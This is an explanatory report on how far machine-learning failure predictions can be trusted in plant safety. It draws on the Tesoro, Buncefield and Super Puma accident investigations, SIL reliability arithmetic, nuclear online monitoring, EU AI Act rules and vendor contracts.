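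Hydrogen had weakened the steel. At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen atoms seep into steel and react with its carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which can join into cracks.

Refineries predict this damage with the Nelson curves, a chart that George Nelson first drew in 1949 from the industry's experience. For each type of steel, a line separates the temperatures and hydrogen pressures at which damage is possible from those at which engineers don't expect it. The chart is like a fault classifier with two inputs, and its data had familiar problems. Companies reported their own operating conditions, often imprecisely, and could give only one hydrogen pressure even for equipment whose conditions varied. Nobody found Nelson's original data after his death.

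The experts who assessed the exchanger used its design temperatures instead of measured ones, even though it fouled badly enough to need frequent cleaning. The Board's computer simulation suggests that the hottest section sometimes ran above the limit for carbon steel. If Tesoro had known this, its own rules would have required an inspection for hydrogen damage.

The line was also wrong. The section that burst had probably operated below it, in the region considered safe, and the coldest damaged part ran up to 120°F below it. These temperatures are estimates because no instruments measured conditions inside that part of the system. But the Board also learned of at least eight cases at other refineries in which this type of damage reportedly occurred below the line.

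Nobody ever inspected the exchanger for hydrogen damage. An inspection might have missed it anyway, since the cracks can be microscopic and confined to small areas, and few inspectors have the skill to find them.

The refinery's hazard reviews should have been another check. The 1996 review listed two safeguards, the inspection programme and temperature limits based on the Nelson curve. Review teams assumed that corrosion leaks were not credible in equipment covered by the inspection programme. But the company also used the curve to decide what to inspect for hydrogen damage, so the review, the inspections and the temperature limits all depended on it. A new review, 38 days before the explosion, did not identify hydrogen damage to the exchanger's shell as a hazard.

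The seven workers were there to restart a neighbouring group of exchangers after cleaning. The procedure called for one operator outside, but the valves were hard to turn and the exchangers often leaked during startup, so a supervisor had asked five more to help. Needless maintenance would create the same risk by bringing people close to hazardous equipment while it is stopping or starting.

The Board concluded that refineries cannot rely on the carbon-steel curve to prevent these failures. It recommended steels with more chromium, which resist the damage much better, so the prediction matters less. It also criticised the refinery for requiring "proof of danger rather than proof of effective safety implementation". A plant would make the same mistake if it treated a model's normal score as a reason not to look for a fault.

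### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch

A petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major-accident hazards, explains how two protections failed together.

A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room. An independent switch was supposed to close the pipeline valves if the petrol rose too high. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing in. The control room's three level alarms all used the reading from that gauge, so none sounded, and the switch didn't work either.

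Petrol began to spill at 5:37 am, about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded just after 6 am. The fire burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The toll might have been much worse if the explosion hadn't happened early on a Sunday.

The supervisors used the alarms to control filling, so nothing prompted them to check a tank that appeared to have room left. The most useful contrary evidence was the flow in the pipeline filling the tank, but the control room had no display of it. Shortly before the explosion, that flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. A machine-learning model would have needed the same flow data to detect the problem, because a steady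 level is normal for a tank that isn't filling.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times they called in the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. The supervisors didn't log every fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch failed because the contractor's staff left its test lever unlocked. A padlock had to hold the lever in its normal position after a test, but the staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in, or could fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

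The same contractor worked on both the gauge and the switch, and managers monitored the reliability of neither. An engineer who multiplied the two failure rates because the devices were separate could therefore have underestimated the chance of both failing. The regulators found that the depot relied more on the switch because of problems with the gauge, and more on the gauge because the switch was often faulty. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

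### A real warning judged unimportant

Super Puma helicopters carried workers to and from oil platforms in the North Sea. One crashed in 2009 and another in 2016, each after a planet gear, one of several gears that circle inside the main gearbox, cracked and broke. Both times, the gearbox burst and the rotor came off.

The gearboxes had vibration sensors and magnetic chip detectors. A chip detector catches steel particles from the oil and records a warning when a particle bridges its two electrical contacts.

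The first crash, on 1 April 2009, killed all 16 people on board. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traces the warnings to 24 March, when the system recorded 667 from the chip detector nearest the failing gear. The helicopter's data card hadn't closed properly, possibly because it was full, so the ground computer displayed none of them.

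More warnings came on 25 March, and an engineer found a particle nearly 3 mm long on the detector. He didn't consider it unusual, because the crew had replaced the rotor head a few weeks earlier. Even so, the operator planned to replace the gearbox.

The vibration data also showed an odd trend in a different part of the gearbox, and the operator's engineers phoned the manufacturer about it. The engineers said they also mentioned the particle and where they had found it, but the manufacturer's specialist understood that the particle came from the part with the odd trend. The manufacturer advised them to identify the particle using a standard task card, and said the helicopter could fly the next morning if they found nothing abnormal.

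Using the card, the engineers decided that the particle was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the card classed as "unimportant". They cancelled the gearbox replacement. They did not follow a separate procedure in the maintenance manual and did not open the module to look for more particles on the magnets inside.

The particle had come from the gear that later failed, but the vibration trend turned out to be caused by an error in the ground software. The manufacturer had therefore received a real alarm and a false one at the same time, which probably made the misunderstanding more likely.

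After the warning, the engineers drained and filtered the oil, and then checked the chip detectors whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. But the detectors were poorly placed to find further damage. A ring of magnets, fitted to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox, also reduced the chance that a particle would reach a detector. The checks found no more particles in the 36 flying hours before the crash.

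On the last flight, the system recorded another chip warning about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure. The pilots didn't know about the warning, and radioed that the helicopter was serviceable seconds before they lost control.

### A learned detector on the same data

GE Aviation had developed a machine-learning anomaly detector for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. It learned the normal vibration of each gearbox part from a fleet of helicopters. After the fatal 2009 crash, investigators asked the company to run the same method on the helicopter's records. The method found no anomalies related to the gear failure, and the data for that set of gears were well within the fleet's normal range.

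The problem was the input data, so a better model would probably not have helped. Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance. Bearings inside planet gears also move around the gearbox, which makes their signal even harder to isolate. The manufacturer reviewed every known case of this kind of bearing damage on the helicopter type up to August 2010, and none had changed the vibration signature. All were found because the gears shed metal. For this fault, a plant-style calculation that multiplied the miss rates of vibration monitoring and chip detection would have wrongly treated vibration monitoring as a working check.

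The manufacturer had stopped supporting another check in 1986, the analysis of oil samples for microscopic metal. Operators had commonly used this analysis, which can reveal wear before it produces particles large enough for a chip detector. In a letter to operators, the manufacturer accepted that the analysis found some failures early, but argued that waiting for the other warnings never put safety at risk, and that the analysis cost money and led to unjustified gearbox removals. A plant could use much the same argument to drop an inspection after buying a model.

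An earlier accident had shown that the other warnings could fail. In 1980, an older type of Puma crashed in Brunei after a similar gear failure, killing all 12 people on board. Its gearbox had been shedding metal for six weeks, but maintenance staff misread the permitted amount because of an unfamiliar metric term. Investigators had the old oil samples analysed again and found that the deterioration had been detectable early enough to act on. Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the manufacturer add another way to detect gearbox damage, such as analysing debris in the oil. Oil analysis might not have caught the 2009 crack, though, because a crack that starts below the surface sheds no metal until it breaks through.

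### A second crash without any warning

On 29 April 2016, a newer Super Puma crashed near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), the crew received no warning before the rotor came off. The investigators found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed.

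The crack began at a microscopic pit on a bearing surface and spread beneath it. Nobody had anticipated this type of failure. After the 2009 crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had required operators to remove the ring of magnets and check the chip detectors more often. These sensible changes improved detection of metal particles, but this crack released very few.

The Norwegian investigators concluded that the actions taken after 2009 were insufficient. EASA's *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway* responds that people should judge those actions by what was known at the time. The 2009 investigation hadn't found the root cause of the crack, because several parts of the gear were never recovered.

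However, the manufacturer could have learned more. Few of these gears reached their planned service life, and it did not routinely examine the ones that failed inspection. Jarvis and Sleight describe a gear removed in 2005 because of surface damage. The laboratory that examined it did not identify a crack that was also present. If it had, the manufacturer might have acted four years before the first crash. A plant loses the same kind of evidence when it discards the parts it replaces.

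The Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) says in one of its recommendations that it might not be possible to design a sufficiently effective warning system for such gears. If so, the remedy has to be a better gearbox design, just as it was better steel at the refinery.

### Faults that monitoring caught

Monitoring also finds dangerous faults in time. In March 2011, engineers found several small particles on a chip detector in another Super Puma. They monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours, found nothing more and ended the extra checks. In April, they found three more particles during a routine inspection. They took the gearbox apart and found a planet gear with five damaged areas on its bearing surface after only 669 flying hours.

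A scheduled inspection in April found the particles, which neither the cockpit light nor the monitoring software had warned of. In July 2010, a routine inspection of the same helicopter had found a failing bearing in its previous gearbox, which the automatic system had also missed. It is unknown whether either fault would have caused a crash, since a damaged gear might have lasted until its next overhaul.

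Automatic monitoring has also had successes, mostly where the sensors are close to the part. Jarvis and Sleight report that it works well for tail rotor drive shaft bearings. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) credits the first monitoring systems, installed in the early 1990s, with a significant part of the fall in accidents caused by technical failures. This is the regulator's opinion, and it doesn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of other safety improvements.

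In two trials on working helicopters, GE Aviation found that its learned detector outperformed the older fixed thresholds and detected both mechanical problems and faulty sensors. The Civil Aviation Authority expected the detector to make gearbox monitoring satisfactory, even though the method had found nothing wrong with the gear that failed in 2009. GE Aviation couldn't tell how many gearbox faults the detector had correctly detected, because it received no reports of what workshops found inside the gearboxes that operators had removed.

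## What should a prediction be allowed to decide?

A plant needs only fairly modest evidence to let a model choose which pump a technician inspects first, because the technician still inspects every pump. Before letting it lengthen the time between inspections, the plant needs to know how many dangerous faults the model misses, and few plants have had enough failures to find out. Replacing an automatic trip with a model takes stronger evidence still. Safety standards set a numerical requirement for this, but most official texts on AI do not.

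### Uses in order of consequence

| What the model decides | Result of a wrong prediction | Evidence the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines to inspect first | A faulty machine waits longer, but not past its scheduled date | The ranking finds faults sooner than the current order |
| Whether to add a repair | A crew opens a healthy machine and may cause a leak | Precision at the plant's own base rate, checked on opened machines |
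| Whether to postpone a repair | The part fails before the new date | Share and size of late estimates on machines close to failure |
| How long to wait between inspections | Faults develop unseen between visits | Miss rate for dangerous faults, counted per fault and not per data window |
| When to shut down, in place of a trip | Nothing else may stop the accident | Miss rate as low as the trip's, with very few false shutdowns |

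Setting inspection priorities is the least risky use of a model, but it can become much riskier if low-ranked machines go uninspected. A crew that has time for only 150 of its 200 pumps each quarter and always starts at the top of the model's list may never visit the bottom 50. The plant therefore needs an inspection deadline for every machine, whatever its score.

When a prediction calls for an extra repair, checking the machine with a handheld meter before anyone opens it removes many of the false alarms. The plant can make a similar check before it postpones a repair. Without that check, the plant depends on a lower bound for the machine's remaining life, and a 99% bound needs data from at least 99 comparable machines that ran to failure.

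If a factory lengthens an inspection interval because it has a predictive model, the model has to catch most of the faults that the less frequent inspections miss. In the earlier example of a worn pump seal, inspections every three months miss 1% of worn seals, inspections every six months miss 10%, and yearly inspections miss 55%. To keep the overall miss rate at 1%, the model has to catch 90% of the seals that six-monthly inspections miss, or more than 98% of those that yearly inspections miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 90% of worn seals requires testing it on 29 of them without a miss, and showing 98.2% requires about 160. Both required catch rates assume that the model's misses are independent of the inspectors'.

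### What a protective trip has to achieve

A trip on a solvent pump might consist of a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process plants. Under both, engineers first work out how reliable the trip has to be. Suppose the pressure would exceed the safe limit once in 10 years, and the company accepts a burst no more than once in 500 years. The trip may then fail at most one in 50 of the times it is needed, which is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02.

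The standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that must act more than about once a year, the standards use a failure rate per hour instead.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
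| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

Engineers estimate a trip's PFD by adding the PFDs of its sensor, logic and valve. Suppose the sensor is a pressure switch that fails silently once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A failure then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch's PFD is roughly 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.01. Testing it only every five years raises the PFD to 0.05. If the valve contributes 0.02, the sensor and logic together must contribute less than 0.08 for the trip to meet SIL 1.

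If a learned model replaces the sensor and logic, it may miss up to 8% of dangerous conditions at the loosest end of SIL 1. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, it must detect 36 dangerous conditions in a row. At the strict end, it must detect about 300 in a row, even if the valve never fails.

At a miss rate of 10%, which is already too high for this trip, the best detectors on unseen bearings had false-alarm rates between 7% and 60%. With one decision every 30 seconds, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would shut the plant down about three times a day. Each shutdown is followed by a restart, and the seven workers killed at the Tesoro refinery died during a restart.

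More data would not solve two other problems. A technician can test a pressure switch by feeding it a high-pressure signal and watching whether the valve closes. A failure predictor has no equivalent test, because no single signal represents every way a seal can fail. The PFD formula assumes that parts break at random and that testing and repair restore them, but a model that can't recognise one kind of crack will miss it every time.

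IEC 61508 calls such built-in errors systematic failures. Engineers control them mainly through careful specification, design and checking. This is easiest when they can write down the rule the software must follow, and harder with a learned model, which gets its rule from examples.

A model could still count as a weaker layer of protection. IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a control system not built as a safety function. The same limit would presumably apply to a maintenance model running on ordinary plant software, however accurate its past predictions.

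### Where a regulator let monitoring replace a schedule

Nuclear plants traditionally calibrated their pressure, level and flow transmitters at fixed intervals. Online monitoring compares transmitters that measure the same thing. If four of them read 100.0, 100.1, 99.9 and 101.2 bar, the average is 100.3 bar. The last reading is 0.9 bar from the average, more than twice as far as any other, so a technician calibrates that transmitter and can leave the rest.

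The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved this approach in 2000, subject to fourteen conditions. According to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, plants found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the approval. That project summary comes from AMS, which sells the technology. AMS submitted its own method in July 2020, and NRC (2021) accepted it, with limits, in a safety evaluation of 11 August 2021. AMS reports that six reactor units have approved licence changes and that more applications have been submitted.

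Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has used online monitoring for more than a decade. It calibrates the transmitters that seem to have drifted. It also calibrates one from each group regardless of the data, because comparing transmitters can't reveal a drift they all share.

This is the best argument for letting predictions change a schedule. Several instruments measure the same quantity, so staff can always check one reading against the others, and each calibration shows whether the software was right. The protection system still works as before. However, comparing readings doesn't require machine learning, so the approval is a better precedent for condition-based schedules than for learned models.

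### Credit or advice only

A failure forecast for a single pump has few of these advantages. The plant usually has no second pump with exactly the same wear for comparison, and it rarely learns whether a warning was right. If it cancels inspections because of the model's predictions, it also loses evidence about the model's reliability, since each inspection is a chance to find a fault the model missed. Using the model only for advice keeps those inspections in place.

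Using predictions only as advice also has risks. Crews keep opening healthy equipment on schedule, and some openings cause leaks. Calling a prediction advisory also doesn't ensure that people treat it as advice. The truck technicians studied by Harris and Yellen were free to ignore their tool, but they still repaired less when it gave no warning.

How much a prediction decides should depend on how the part fails and how often staff can check the prediction. Staff can measure the gradual change in a clogging filter or a drifting sensor, so a plant could reasonably lengthen maintenance intervals for these parts step by step as the measurements confirm the forecasts. For a sudden shaft failure, or a crack that no instrument registers, the plant should use the model only to add inspections.

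### What EU law counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes some safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, clarified the term "safety component". Software qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for tasks such as optimisation or quality control doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

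Failure prediction can fall on either side of this line. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the July change, list detecting wear in parts "whose failure may lead to harm" as an example of a safety function, and missed detections and drift as examples of malfunctions. But the part on critical infrastructure excludes predictive maintenance that is one of a range of safety measures, because it "merely helps prevent failures". For example, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, such a tool on a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently.

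These examples are consistent if each tool is judged by what else would prevent an injury when it misses a failure. But those other safeguards can change after the sale. If the pipeline operator stops its patrols because the tool seems reliable, a miss becomes more dangerous, even though the software and the vendor's description of it are the same.

None of the main duties applies yet in December 2026:

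| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its stricter procedure for some machine-learning safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for uses such as critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components of products such as pressure equipment, and matching rules for machinery |

The stricter procedure in the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials confirmed that these products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks compliance. It isn't obvious whether a model that engineers train once and then freeze counts as "self-evolving".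 The Commission's non-binding explanatory guide was still in preparation in April.

The July change also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the wait until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo". But if the Commission meets its deadline, the wait will be due mainly to the decision to postpone the AI Act's own rules for products from 2027 to 2028. Meanwhile, the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.

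The AI Act's rules also mostly exempt systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A plant that regularly retrains an older model will have to work out whether retraining counts as such a change.

### Standards and guidance for learned models

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, so a plant can't certify a model against this one.

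Its successor is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that ISO/IEC planned to have the same scope. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples volume, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers who wanted to use a learned model in a SIL 1 function that spring therefore had no complete specification to follow.

The most detailed guidance for plant operators is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their example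 is large language models (LLMs), so it is less clear how far the warning extends to a small vibration classifier.

Other parts of the guidance apply directly to failure prediction. CISA and its partners tell operators to find out how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of real events. They recommend testing away from production first and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual work. In their example of a maintenance model, the software can read plant data but can't change anything.

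Their worked business case is weaker. It describes a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the plant might replace equipment too early, and it doesn't mention missed failures. The success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, so a project could meet all three while dangerous failures increased.

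### Testing the safeguards

Plants can run a model alongside their existing inspections before they let it change anything. Inspectors shouldn't see its output during the trial, or they may relax their own checks. To support a claim of 90% recall, the trial has to last until inspections have found about 30 worn seals, which could take one year or three decades. Defects that both the model and the inspectors miss stay hidden, so the trial works best if staff also examine parts they remove for other reasons.

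After the trial, a plant can keep inspecting some machines that the model does not flag. This catches some faults and keeps technicians in practice, but it is weak evidence of how many faults the model misses. Suppose 1% of machines are faulty and a crew checks 240 unflagged ones at random in a year, finding nothing wrong. The 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged machines that are faulty is about 1.2%, so the model could still be missing every fault. Showing that the share is below 0.1%, which would mean the model misses no more than about a tenth of faults, would take roughly 3,000 inspections that find no fault. Plants that cannot do that many should direct some inspections to machines where the model is most likely to miss faults, as Sizewell B does with its one extra transmitter per group.

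The case for independent sensors comes mostly from accidents. At Buncefield, all three level alarms depended on the gauge that had stuck. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output with other instruments or their own senses. But a second sensor helps only if the fault affects what it measures. The cracked helicopter gear left no sign in the vibration data.

Rules for switching a model off need a trigger and a fallback. A plant could revert to its old schedule when a sensor fails or when readings leave the range of the training data. Changed inputs aren't a reliable trigger on their own, because predictions can go badly wrong while the readings stay in their usual range, as in Lawal and colleagues' air-quality record. So the plant should also suspend any credit given to the model when it confirms that the model missed a dangerous fault, until someone has found out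 why.

Returning to the old inspection schedule can be harder to arrange than the trigger for switching the model off. Suppose a plant with 200 pumps has gone from inspecting each pump every three months to every twelve, with the inspections spread evenly over the year. On the day it switches the model off, about 150 pumps are overdue under the old schedule. The old crew, inspecting about 67 pumps a month, would need more than two months to clear the backlog, and the plant may no longer employ that crew. The number of inspections a plant can restore quickly should limit how far it lengthens the interval.

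### Who bears the cost of a missed failure

Contracts often leave most of that cost with the plant. *AI Predictive Maintenance in the Manufacturing and Supply Chains* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner in the National Law Review, describes vendor agreements that cap liability at the subscription fee and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. Vendors may also blame a missed failure on the customer's sensors. The firm advises car-parts suppliers to negotiate warranties based on recall and precision instead of "95% accuracy", along with data-quality standards, higher caps and an exception to the exclusion for foreseeable production losses.

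A recall warranty is hard to enforce when failures are rare. Suppose a vendor promises 95% recall but the model really achieves 80%, and the plant has three failures in a year. The model has a 51% chance of catching all three, in which case the customer would see no breach. Even one miss would be weak evidence of a breach, because a model with 95% recall has a 14% chance of missing at least one of the three.

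Duties that don't depend on the plant's own failure count would be more useful for safety. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and that operators decide when to switch off AI features. A plant could also ask for notice of every retraining and a record of the failures the model missed at other customers' sites. A vendor with hundreds of customers may see enough failures to estimate the miss rate when no single plant can.

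Payment after an accident doesn't protect the people beside the pump, although a vendor that expects to pay for missed failures has more reason to look for them. The Foley & Lardner article, which is about production losses, mentions longer replacement intervals, or no routine replacement at all, as a possible benefit of accurate predictions. A contract should therefore state which inspections and replacements the vendor considers safe to reduce, and on what evidence. If the vendor won't put that in writing, the plant has good reason to keep its current schedule.
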